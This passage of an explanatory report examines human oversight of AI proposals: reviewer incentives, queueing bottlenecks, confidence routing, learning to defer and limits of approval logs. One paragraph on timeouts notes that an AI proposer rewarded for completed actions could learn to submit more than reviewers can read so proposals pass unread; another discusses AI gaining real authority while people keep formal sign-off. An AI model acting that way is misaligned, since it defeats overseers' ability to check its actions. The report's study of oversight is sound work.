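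This tests the model's logic on one AI system whose instructions stated the costs. It is not evidence about people, who are rarely told the costs and may be tired or bored. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* provides some evidence about people from an online fact-checking experiment. Participants put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions, although they also gave those predictions too little weight.

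### When someone else pays for the mistake

The best checking time depends on *c*, the loss from an escape, but the reviewer may bear only part of that loss. Suppose the organisation loses 600 minutes to each escape and the reviewer loses only 60. The reviewer's threshold is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. If the proposer errs 5% of the time, the reviewer loses the least time by not checking at all. The organisation then loses an expected 30 minutes per draft, compared with 14.4 under the best policy.

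Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar result for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work one out independently. A rational person accepts the AI's answer if

*P*(AI right) ≥ *P*(person right) − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

where *λ* is the cost of the effort, *γ* the reward for a correct answer and *β* the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort is worth 20 pence and the reward and penalty are £1 each, the last term is 0.1. Someone who would be right 90% of the time then accepts answers that are right only 80% of the time, even if they know both figures exactly.

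Holstein and colleagues tested different bonuses on 180 people who classified distorted images with AI advice. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 for any correct answer they had worked out themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, plus another 6 for a correct answer they had worked out themselves, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. This targeted bonus reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved the combined performance of person and AI. The second group's bonus, which applied to every image, encouraged people to pursue the extra money at the expense of accuracy.

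Reviewers' behaviour may also change suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change which option is best for them. A more accurate AI can even make some workers less valuable to their employer, because they respond by delegating more and checking less.

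### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied what happens when an employer tries to pay people to watch for AI errors. Wharton's summary calls their conclusion a "human-AI contracting paradox", because motivating people to look for errors costs more as the errors become rarer.

In a simple example, an employer cannot see how carefully a reviewer checks the AI's outputs, so it pays a bonus for each correct final output. Careful checking takes £1 worth of effort and catches every fault. A reviewer who approves everything still earns the bonus whenever the AI is right, so checking raises the chance of earning it by only *q*, the AI's error rate. The reviewer will check only if *q* times the bonus is at least £1. So the bonus must be at least £10 if the AI errs 10% of the time, £100 at 1% and £1,000 at 0.1%. Once the reviewer checks, every output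 is correct, so the employer pays the bonus every time.

Suppose an escape costs the employer £600. At an error rate of 1%, £1 of effort prevents £6 of expected harm, so checking is worthwhile. But the employer would have to pay £100 to get that effort, so it is better off without the check. According to Wharton's summary, rational employers may let the AI run unchecked, delay adopting it, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making inspection faster or easier, which would lower *κ*.

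Yin, Su and Li prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs and the reviewer is risk-neutral, the expected payment needed to sustain effort grows at least as fast as 1/*q*. More complicated pay rules may slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit if it depends only on accuracy. The proof assumes that pay for a task cannot fall below zero. An employer that could impose large fines for escapes might avoid the problem, but it might struggle to hire reviewers.

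Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to catch errors planted as tests. In the example above, suppose 5% of proposals contain a planted error and the reviewer earns £20 for correcting each one. Checking is then worth £1 per proposal to the reviewer on average, however rarely the AI makes a real mistake, and the employer pays £1 per proposal instead of £100.

This works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues pay for a corrected answer, but a reviewer who can only approve or block could collect every bonus by blocking everything, so the employer would also have to penalise false vetoes.

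### Approval by someone who knows less

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) show that approving without checking can be sensible even when the person approving bears the full consequences. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior may have the right to reject a subordinate's proposal but lack the information to use it well.

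In their model, a subordinate investigates several projects and recommends one. The superior can also investigate, but this takes effort. If she learns which project is best for her, she chooses it. If she learns nothing, she approves the recommendation, because it benefits her on average and some of the projects are too bad to risk choosing one herself. In that case she still has formal authority, but the subordinate has real authority.

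Finding out which projects are good is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to the superior. *B* is her profit from her best project, *α* is the share of that profit she expects from the subordinate's favourite project, and *e* is the chance that the subordinate has found out which projects are good. If *B* is £1,000, *α* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.9, the information is worth £280. If *α* rises to 0.95 and *e* to 0.99, it is worth only about £60. A more capable and better aligned subordinate therefore gives her less reason to investigate.

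*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggested applying this model to human control of AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argued that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal sign-off.

Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the subordinate. A superior with many subordinates investigates each proposal less, and one facing a short deadline may approve after a cursory look. A reviewer with a queue can face both pressures. Aghion and Tirole find that overload has an advantage, because subordinates who expect less interference work harder to find good projects. This advantage probably does not extend to AI proposers, because most AI systems do not work harder when they expect fewer vetoes.

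An uninformed superior can still use her veto to demand evidence. If her subordinate can provide proof that she can verify, she can withhold approval until the proof rules out the harmful projects. A manager who cannot read code could likewise require a coding agent's change to pass an agreed set of tests.

### Telling sensible approval from harmful approval

Approving without checking is harmful when the true error rate is above the organisation's threshold. The right response then depends on why the reviewer does not check.

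| True error rate | Reviewer's position | Explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Knows the rate | Checking is not worthwhile | Keep auditing a sample |
| Above the threshold | Believes it is below | Over-trust | Show the reviewer the audited rate |
| Above the threshold | Knows the rate but bears little of the cost | Poor incentives | Reward catching seeded errors |
| Above the threshold | Wants to check but has no time | Bottleneck | Add reviewers or send them fewer cases |

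The organisation can estimate *q* by having a random sample of proposals re-reviewed blind, and *κ* by timing reviewers on seeded test cases. Records of past mistakes can help it estimate *c* and *R*. It also needs to ask reviewers how often they think the proposer errs. Their beliefs may stay wrong, because a reviewer who has stopped checking no longer sees the errors. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites theoretical work by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors may never learn whether a machine is better than they are, partly because they check selectively.

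Review times and catch rates alone cannot settle the question. In Lijo's example, a rational reviewer facing a 1% error rate spends 50 seconds on each draft and catches 15% of the faults. If each missed fault led to a loss of 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the same reviewer should spend 12 minutes and catch 92%. Override counts can also mislead because, as Aghion and Tirole noticed, subordinates may stop proposing things they expect their superior to reject.

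Lijo's reanalysis of an experiment with management consultants shows how ambiguous the data can be. On a task that GPT-4 handled badly, consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. The time saved was worth the lost accuracy only if fixing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or judged correctly that little was at stake for them.

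An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying the stakes or telling people the true error rate. If people checked for longer when errors were more common or more serious, they were probably weighing the benefits of checking against the effort. If their checking time hardly changed, habit would be a better explanation. Records from software development offer some evidence of habit.

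The comparison also has to be made separately for each kind of proposal. Suppose 95% of proposals are routine, with an error rate of 0.1%, and the other 5% are unusual, with an error rate of 8.1%. Each unusual proposal is worth about 11 minutes of checking, but the average error rate is 0.5%, which is below Lijo's threshold and so seems to justify approving everything.

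## Review capacity and the choice of cases that reach a person

A reviewer who wants to check every case properly may not have the time. For example, a reviewer who needs six minutes per case on average can handle 10 an hour. The table shows the total time this reviewer's cases spend waiting and in review as the proposer speeds up.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from arrival to decision | Average cases waiting or under review |
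|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The average time a case spends waiting and under review, in hours, is 1/(*s* − *a*), where *s* is the number of cases the reviewer can handle per hour and *a* is the number that arrive per hour. If the reviewer can handle 10 cases per hour, going from 8 arrivals to 9.5 adds 19% to the work but quadruples the average time, from half an hour to two hours. This happens because cases arrive in clumps, and a reviewer with little spare time takes a long while to clear each clump.

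This is the standard single-server queue. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that one reviewer takes cases in order and never tires or hurries, and that nobody withdraws a case. The figures are long-run averages, which a busy queue may not reach within a working day.

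Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows for other patterns of review time:

average wait before review = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × average review time

Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and *v* is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. The table uses *v* = 1. If every review took exactly six minutes, *v* would be 0, and at 9 arrivals an hour a case would take 33 minutes instead of 60. If a few very long reviews raised *v* to 4, a case would take 141 minutes.

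Long cases are a particular problem with AI drafts, because an error that reviewers miss can take a long time to repair later. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51 but makes the time much more variable. Tasks then wait longer than they would without AI, unless doing everything by hand would have kept people busy more than about 76% of the time.

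### How a bottleneck becomes rubber-stamping

At 12 arrivals an hour, the reviewer falls behind by two cases every hour, or about 16 in an eight-hour day. The queue stops growing only if the average review takes less than five minutes. To get back to a half-hour turnaround, the reviewer has to finish 14 cases an hour, at about 4.3 minutes each. Under Lijo's search formula, if finding a fault takes five minutes on average, the catch rate drops from 70% to 58%. At 60 arrivals an hour, the reviewer has less than a minute per case and catches fewer than 18% of faults. A manager who keeps the same turnaround target as volume rises can therefore cause rubber-stamping without asking anyone to check less.

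Even a reviewer who cares only about the overall result should check less when the queue is long. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a draft is worth checking only if its chance of containing an error is above

*θκ*/*K*

where *κ* is again the average time to find a fault, *K* is the loss from an escape and *θ* is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time. This resembles Lijo's threshold, but *θ* now includes the delay that each minute of checking imposes on the cases behind it, so it rises with congestion. In one numerical example, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens reviews and raises the threshold from 11% to 33%. The reviewer then passes a draft with a one-in-four chance of error without checking it, although the same draft would have received a check before.

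Rushing reviews can also create more work. If 12 cases arrive each hour and each review takes four minutes, reviews fill 48 minutes of the hour. If one case in 20 then comes back to the same reviewer and takes an hour to repair, repairs add an average of 36 minutes. The reviewer now has 84 minutes of work for every hour, so the queue starts growing again.

Some evidence suggests that people review less thoroughly when they have less time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

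### Comparing the remedies

The table applies seven remedies to the reviewer who faces 12 arrivals an hour.

| Remedy | Effect on the queue | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second reviewer | Average time falls to about 9 minutes | Another salary |
| Cap proposals at 8 an hour | Average time falls to 30 minutes | Four proposals an hour wait or never appear |
| Review a random two-thirds | Reviewed cases take 30 minutes | A third of bad proposals pass unread |
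| Batch similar cases | Capacity rises if cases share background | Cases wait for the batch to fill |
| Block on timeout | Queue stays bounded | At least two proposals an hour fail unread |
| Approve on timeout | Queue stays bounded | At least two proposals an hour take effect unread |
| Route only doubtful cases | Depends on the share that is doubtful | Confident errors pass unread |

The nine-minute average for two reviewers is based on a shared queue. If each had a separate queue with half the cases, the average would be 15 minutes, because one reviewer could be idle while cases waited for the other.

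Whether sampling beats hurrying depends on how long it takes to understand a case. In 48 minutes, a reviewer can hurry through all 12 cases at four minutes each or sample eight at random and spend six minutes on each. By Lijo's formula, the reviewer catches 55% of all faults by hurrying and 47% by sampling, because the first few minutes on a case are the most productive. But if the reviewer needs three minutes to understand each case before starting to look for faults, they catch only 18% by hurrying and 30% by sampling.

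Batching saves time when cases share the same background. If a reviewer spends three of the six minutes per case on that background, a batch of four cases takes 15 minutes instead of 24, and capacity rises to 16 cases an hour. A single "approve all" button would save even more time, but one careless click could release every bad proposal in the batch.

A timeout rule determines what happens to a proposal that nobody has read by a deadline. When 12 proposals arrive each hour and reviewers can read 10, at least 16 time out in an eight-hour day once the backlog has built up. If 10% of proposals are bad, approving by default releases an average of 1.6 unread bad proposals a day. Blocking by default stops those but also blocks about 14 good ones. It makes sense to approve by default when an action is easy to reverse and to block by default otherwise.

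When proposals are approved unless the reviewer objects, a proposer can get some through unread by submitting more than the reviewer can read. An AI system rewarded for completed actions could learn to do this. Default approval can also occur without a time limit. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which a language model passes doubtful questions to human experts. When the experts' queue is full, the system gives the user the AI's answer, however doubtful it is.

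*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting each reviewer's maximum load by level of risk. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. These measures protect the time available for each case, but they reduce the speed that led the organisation to automate.

### The case for limiting the flow

Naito argues that hiring cannot solve the problem for long if the volume of AI output keeps growing at a compound rate. Proper review is possible only if

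*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of submissions in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs and *C* is the reviewer time available. If the load *V* × *L* grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Lowering the growth rate is more effective, and halving a moderate rate roughly doubles the time left. In the example above, a second reviewer would bring capacity to 20 cases an hour, but 12 arrivals growing at 30% a year would exceed that in about two years.

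The number of harmful approvals can rise even if AI makes screening more accurate. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

Naito's proposal, also called Flow-by-Flow, is meant for institutions such as patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work, mistakes can do serious harm and no mechanical test can establish that a submission is correct. It limits the load on reviewers without judging content, since an AI judge could make the errors that review is meant to catch and a human judge would use up the time the limit is meant to save. The proposal has three parts:

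- A score estimates the load of each submission from features that a program can count, such as the number of claims, pages and references.
- A cap fixes the total hours that reviewers spend in each period. Unfinished work carries over.
- A submission that scores too high, or exceeds the submitter's allowance, enters the queue only after the submitter pays a cost in time. In Naito's illustration, a person with verified identity waits in an office for two hours, or longer for a heavier submission.

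The waiting requirement relies on the fact that AI can generate 100,000 submissions for almost nothing but cannot wait in an office 100,000 times. Naito does not recommend the requirement as it stands. It would burden people who are disabled, poor or far from an office, while rich applicants could pay others to wait. It would also deter only low-value submissions. If someone expected to gain 10,000 from a submission and paid a proxy 30 an hour to wait, the base waiting time would have to exceed 166 hours to deter a submission with twice the threshold score. Many legal systems also guarantee prompt processing.

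The cap protects reviewers' time, but the queue can still grow without limit, so the institution has to ration access openly. Naito compared the full scheme with hiring alone in simulations that used assumed growth rates. In the median run, the full scheme delayed overload from year 5 to year 8, but half of all demand still exceeded capacity by year 10. If applicants learned to evade the score within about six years, the scheme outlasted hiring alone in fewer than half the runs. The limit on submissions was the more robust part of the scheme, though applicants could respond by making each submission longer.

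An organisation that runs its own AI agents can limit their output directly, without waiting rooms or identity checks. It may face the same side effect, because an agent allowed only eight proposals an hour may put more into each one.

### Routing by confidence and learning to defer

Routing lets an AI system handle some cases alone and sends the rest to a person. Under the simplest rule, the system acts alone when its confidence reaches a threshold, such as 90%. Statistical methods can set this threshold to limit the error rate. Another rule, described earlier, sends a case to a person when several models disagree.

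Choosing cases by the AI's confidence alone leaves out how accurate the reviewer would be. If the AI is 70% likely to be right on each of two cases, a confidence rule treats them alike. But if the reviewer would be right 95% of the time on the first and 60% on the second, only the first should go to the reviewer. Learning to defer trains a system to make this distinction. The method goes back to Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag's *Consistent estimators for learning to defer to an expert* (2020) and to slightly earlier work by David Madras and colleagues, which trained the AI and the rule for handing over cases together.

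Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, write the training objective as the average of

(1 − *g*) × [person is wrong] + *g* × [AI is wrong]

where *g* is the probability that the AI keeps the case, and each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Training looks for the predictions and the handover rule that make this average as small as possible. In practice it minimises a smooth substitute, because a count of errors changes in jumps and gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. The training data must include both the correct answer and the person's answer.

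Existing methods assume that the person performs equally well all day. Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 scans in a day, more than three times the usual 50. Their system tracks how many cases the person has handled and sets upper and lower limits on the workload. It was more accurate than earlier methods at the same level of automation, but it was tested on simulated reviewers whose performance improved briefly and then declined with fatigue.

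Saketos and colleagues add the queue to the decision. Their system estimates how often the AI is right at each level of confidence and defers a case if

accuracy at that level < 1 − *M*/*E*

where *E* is the cost of a wrong answer and *M* is the full cost of one more deferral, including the delay it causes to other cases. As the queue fills, *M* rises and the system defers fewer cases. In their experiments a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. With those costs, the system should never defer an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, even when the queue is empty.

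The system estimates its accuracy at each confidence level from the experts' answers, which in this model are always right. But it gets an expert's answer only when it defers a case, so if it overestimates its accuracy at some confidence level, it stops deferring those cases and gets no answers that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues counter this by using a cautious, lower estimate of accuracy until enough expert answers have come in.

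A model's confidence can be a poor guide to which cases need human review. One way to measure confidence is to ask a model the same question 20 times and count how often its answers agree. On a set of medical exam questions, one small model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed, and another only 68%. On those questions, a system that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning system.

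### An experiment on dividing the work

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky test how best to divide cases between an AI and people. Their method relies on one function, *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate *x* of the chance that it is true. (This *V* is unrelated to Naito's.) The estimates are calibrated, so an AI acting alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The best policy is to automate a case when that probability is above *V*(*x*) and give it to a person otherwise.

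How much to tell the person also depends on the shape of *V*. If the curve is convex (bends upwards like a bowl), people do best when they see the AI's exact estimate. If it isn't, a vaguer signal can be better, for example because a precise one makes people stop trying.

This approach doesn't need a theory of how people think, and it allows them to be biased or lazy. But it assumes that their accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI arrived at it or on which other cases the AI automates. If that holds, an organisation can estimate *V* once and predict how well any such policy would work.

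In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. For each statement, they saw a link to a Google search and an estimate of the probability that it was true from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone at 73.3%, but on different statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50%.

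The estimated curve was approximately convex, so the predicted best policy was to automate the confident cases and show people the exact estimate for the rest. The second stage tested this policy and four others in September 2024 on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people see the AI's estimate on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
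| Automate confident cases; people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People judge everything and see one of three levels of estimate | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People judge everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything without an estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest. It beat full automation and every policy in which people judged all the cases. Showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining cases made no detectable difference. All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people working without an estimate, probably because the cases where the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people.

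The accuracy gains were small, but the time savings were large. People who judged every statement with the exact estimate spent an average of 45 seconds on each. With confident cases automated, the average across all statements, including those no person saw, fell to 20 seconds, or 16 if people did not see the estimate. A team with a backlog could therefore handle more than twice as many cases in the same time.

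People did worse than the AI on confident cases mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by 0.1.

They then estimated how the best policy would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy still sent 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but it was less than half a percentage point more accurate than full automation. If people judged every statement after seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

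These figures combine the new model's estimates with *V* as measured in 2024, so they assume that people would respond to the new model as they did to the old one. Some of the model's apparent errors were faults in the answer key, which was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of 20 checked cases where the two disagreed. The experiment weighted wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally and used amateurs with little at stake. It could be worth sending more cases to a person where a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal, or where reviewers have expert knowledge.

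### Sending part of a case

An organisation can also ask a person to judge only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) tried this on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. A language model scored all ten, and a rule chose which ones to send to a human reviewer.

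The rule ranks each aspect by the product of two quantities: how much human judgements vary in ways that the AI's scores do not predict, and how strongly that unexplained variation predicts the paper's final score. If an AI always scores originality two points too high, little human help is needed, because a program can subtract the two points. If it gives every paper the same originality score, a person needs to judge originality, provided that it matters to the outcome.

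A statistical model using GPT-5-mini's scores and three human judgements predicted papers' average review scores with a typical error of 0.475 points on a ten-point scale. The error was 0.481 with all ten human judgements and no AI scores, and about 0.70 with the AI scores alone. The rule for selecting which aspects a human would judge always chose evidence, originality and significance. Predictions were worse when the selection favoured aspects on which the AI and the human seemed likely to disagree most.

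No reviewer took part in the experiment. Another language model extracted the "human" judgements from old reviews, which came with the scores the system was trying to predict, so the results are probably optimistic. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved, because someone who judges three aspects still has to read the paper. The rule never chose ethics, which fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations always send aspects like ethics to a person, even when the rule does not choose them.

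### Confident errors

Every routing rule depends on how the organisation measures doubt, and small technical choices can change which cases a person sees. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions from the British parliament into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the prompt contained examples. All eight matched human coders' labels between 68% and 70% of the time. Yorke then applied the same rule to each set-up, under which an answer goes to a person if its score is below 0.99.

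The share of cases sent to a person ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The default set-up sent 36%, or 432 cases, and left unseen about 126 answers that disagreed with the human labels. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged only about 11 cases and left about 370 such answers unseen. At 10 cases an hour, a reviewer would have needed 43 hours for the default set-up and about one hour for the step-by-step version. Part of the difference may come from how Yorke extracted the scores, since with step-by-step reasoning the score may come from a word before the final answer. The routing was hypothetical, and some of the human labels may be wrong. Even so, an organisation could make the same mistake and believe that its reviewers were seeing the doubtful cases.

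Confidence routing is weakest against errors the AI makes with high confidence, because no person sees them, so nobody corrects the confidence scores. The AI may also repeat such an error on every similar case. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend a full human review of a random sample of cases, whatever their confidence scores.

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases a day and is confident about 900, of which nine are wrong. If a person reviews a random 5% of the confident cases, or 45 a day, the sample will contain an error on only about one day in three. The review is nearly useless for catching individual errors, since 95% of them still pass. But over 20 working days the person reviews 900 cases and, if they find nine errors, can estimate that between 0.5% and 1.9% of confident answers are wrong. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the sample would contain an error on nine days out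 of ten, and the organisation would soon notice.

The sample uses the same limited review time as the rest of the queue. At six minutes each, the 100 doubtful cases take ten hours a day and the 45 sampled ones another four and a half. Saketos and colleagues' method needs fewer reviews, because it stops sending cases at a given level of confidence to a person once the evidence shows the AI is accurate enough at that level. But it assumes that accuracy at each level never changes, and only new reviews of confident cases would reveal a change.

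## What logged approvals and overrides can and cannot measure

A list of who approved what and when is not enough to show whether an AI system or its reviewers are getting worse. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri (2026) gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri thinks many organisations could show six months later that the override happened, but far fewer could show what the clinician saw, how confident the AI appeared or which version of the model was running.

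### What a useful log entry contains

The table shows an entry for an invented AI system that proposes refunds to an online shop's customers.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Refund £240 for a damaged chair | Preserves the original if someone edits it |
| Model version | Version 3.2, instructions of 4 May | Separates errors before and after an update |
| Confidence | 92% | Allows a calibration check |
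| What the reviewer saw | Photo, order history, confidence score | Shows whether the reviewer could have spotted a fault |
| Time spent | Opened 10:02:05, decided 10:02:19 | Exposes approvals too fast for a real check |
| Decision | Approved with a change, one case at a time | Separates considered approvals from bulk or timed-out ones |
| Reason | Refund due, amount wrong | Separates AI errors from other grounds |
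| Edit | £240 became £200 | Gives the size of the error |
| Later outcome | Unknown until the dispute period ends | Adds evidence beyond the reviewer's opinion |

Some of these fields cannot be reconstructed later. Royce Priem, replying to Phiri, pointed out that what the reviewer saw and whether they could still intervene are facts about one moment. A link to the customer's file does not preserve them, because the file may change. The reviewer should also record the reason at the time because, as another participant, Mototsugu Shiraki, warned, "clinical judgment" can justify almost any outcome in retrospect.

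The time field records how long the case was open, not how long anyone looked at it. A very short time is good evidence that the reviewer did not check properly, but a long one may only mean that the reviewer was interrupted. The organisation cannot work out the AI's overall error rate unless it also logs proposals that took effect without review.

### Agreement is not correctness

A logged approval shows that a person let a proposal through with the information and time they had, not that the proposal was correct. Even careful people applying the same rules often disagree. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people judged whether AI customer-service agents had complied with company policy in 120 conversations. Both had the policy document, but at first they agreed on only 65% of the conversations, so one of them must have been wrong about each of the other 42.

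A company that scores or trains its AI on logged decisions treats this kind of agreement as the truth. That is risky because several biases distort the estimates, and not all in the same direction.

### Cases that never get an outcome

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but not when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, because there was no loan to repay. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, named this problem and illustrated it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them.

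Suppose an AI would approve 700 loan applicants. Officers approved 600 of them, of whom 30 defaulted, and refused the other 100. From the log alone, the AI's default rate could be anywhere from 4.3% (30 out of 700), if all 100 refused applicants would have repaid, to 18.6% (130 out of 700), if all 100 would have defaulted.

Analysts often try to fill the gap by reweighting. If officers approve half of the applicants with irregular incomes, each approved applicant counts twice, to stand for a similar one who was refused. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that this often fails because people who are very easy for humans to refuse never appear in the data, so nobody can stand for them. Reweighting also fails if officers act on something they did not record, such as an applicant's evasive answers in an interview. *Identification and Inference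 for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results for that situation. A single figure requires assuming that the recorded information accounts for whose outcomes are observed and that every kind of case has some chance of approval.

Lakkaraju and colleagues compare an AI with human reviewers by using differences in how lenient the reviewers are, a method they call contraction. Suppose officers receive loan applications at random, and a lenient officer approves 90 out of 100 while a strict one approves 80. An analyst takes the lenient officer's 90 loans, removes the 10 that the AI rates as riskiest, and compares the number of defaults among the remaining 80 with the number among the strict officer's 80. This works even if the officers relied on unrecorded information, but it cannot test an AI that would approve more loans than the most lenient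 officer.

A randomised trial can show more than logs alone. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which some officers get AI advice and others do not. The trial shows exactly how the two groups differ in their ability to tell good borrowers from bad ones. It gives only a range for the ability of an AI acting alone, but combining both groups' loans narrows that range. A lender could also grant a small random share of the loans its officers refuse and see whether the borrowers repay, but a hospital could not do the same with a treatment its doctors consider dangerous.

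If reviewers approve 95% of proposals, selective labels (outcomes that can't be observed because a proposal wasn't carried out) affect only the other 5%. More evidence is usually missing about the approvals, because nobody checks most of them.

### Checks that go mainly to blocked cases

Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. It arises when people with a positive test are more likely to get the definitive test that shows whether they are ill. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan that screens 500 people for cancer:

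- Of 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50.
- Of 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if 5 in 40 people with normal scans have cancer, there are about 50 cancers among all 400 people with normal scans. The same reasoning gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans. The scan therefore detects about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983.

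A blocked proposal, like an abnormal scan, often leads to further investigation or debate, while an approved one is rarely examined again. A manager who counts only the investigated cases will overestimate both the share of bad proposals that reviewers catch and the share of good proposals that they block.

The bias is different if both groups get a check but the approved cases get a weaker one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of blood clots in the lung in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 had the definitive X-ray of the arteries, and the other 74 had a different check. An organisation does something similar if it investigates every blocked payment but counts an approved one as correct when nobody complains. That makes review look better than it is, because the victim of a wrong payment may not notice it.

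### Anchoring, easy approvals and policy

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. For example, an insurance assessor who would have valued a damaged car at £800 sees the AI's estimate of £1,200 and settles on £1,100. The log records a £100 correction, although the assessor's own valuation would have been £400 below the AI's.

In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, clinicians changed 57% of their decisions in one group of cancer cases and 47% in another after getting AI assistance. Some of those changes may have been improvements. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* gives clearer evidence of harm, though its analysis included only 30 participants. Bad advice from an AI that did not show its uncertainty made pharmacists less accurate. If people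 follow bad advice like this, their approvals are least informative when the AI is wrong.

Approvals also become less informative when reviewers have to write an explanation only for blocks. Suppose reviewers are unsure about 60 of 1,000 proposals, and 30 of those 60 are bad. If they approve all 60 to avoid writing explanations, the log will contain 30 bad approvals that look the same as confident ones. An "unsure" button would at least let reviewers flag those 60 for a second opinion.

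Overrides can mislead too. A loan officer may refuse a sound application because the branch has reached its monthly lending limit. The AI was right about the applicant, but the log records an override. If 15 of 50 overrides happened for reasons like this, at most 35 are evidence of AI errors. The reason field should therefore let reviewers choose between "the proposal is wrong" and "the proposal is right, but we cannot do it".

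### Estimating the real error rate

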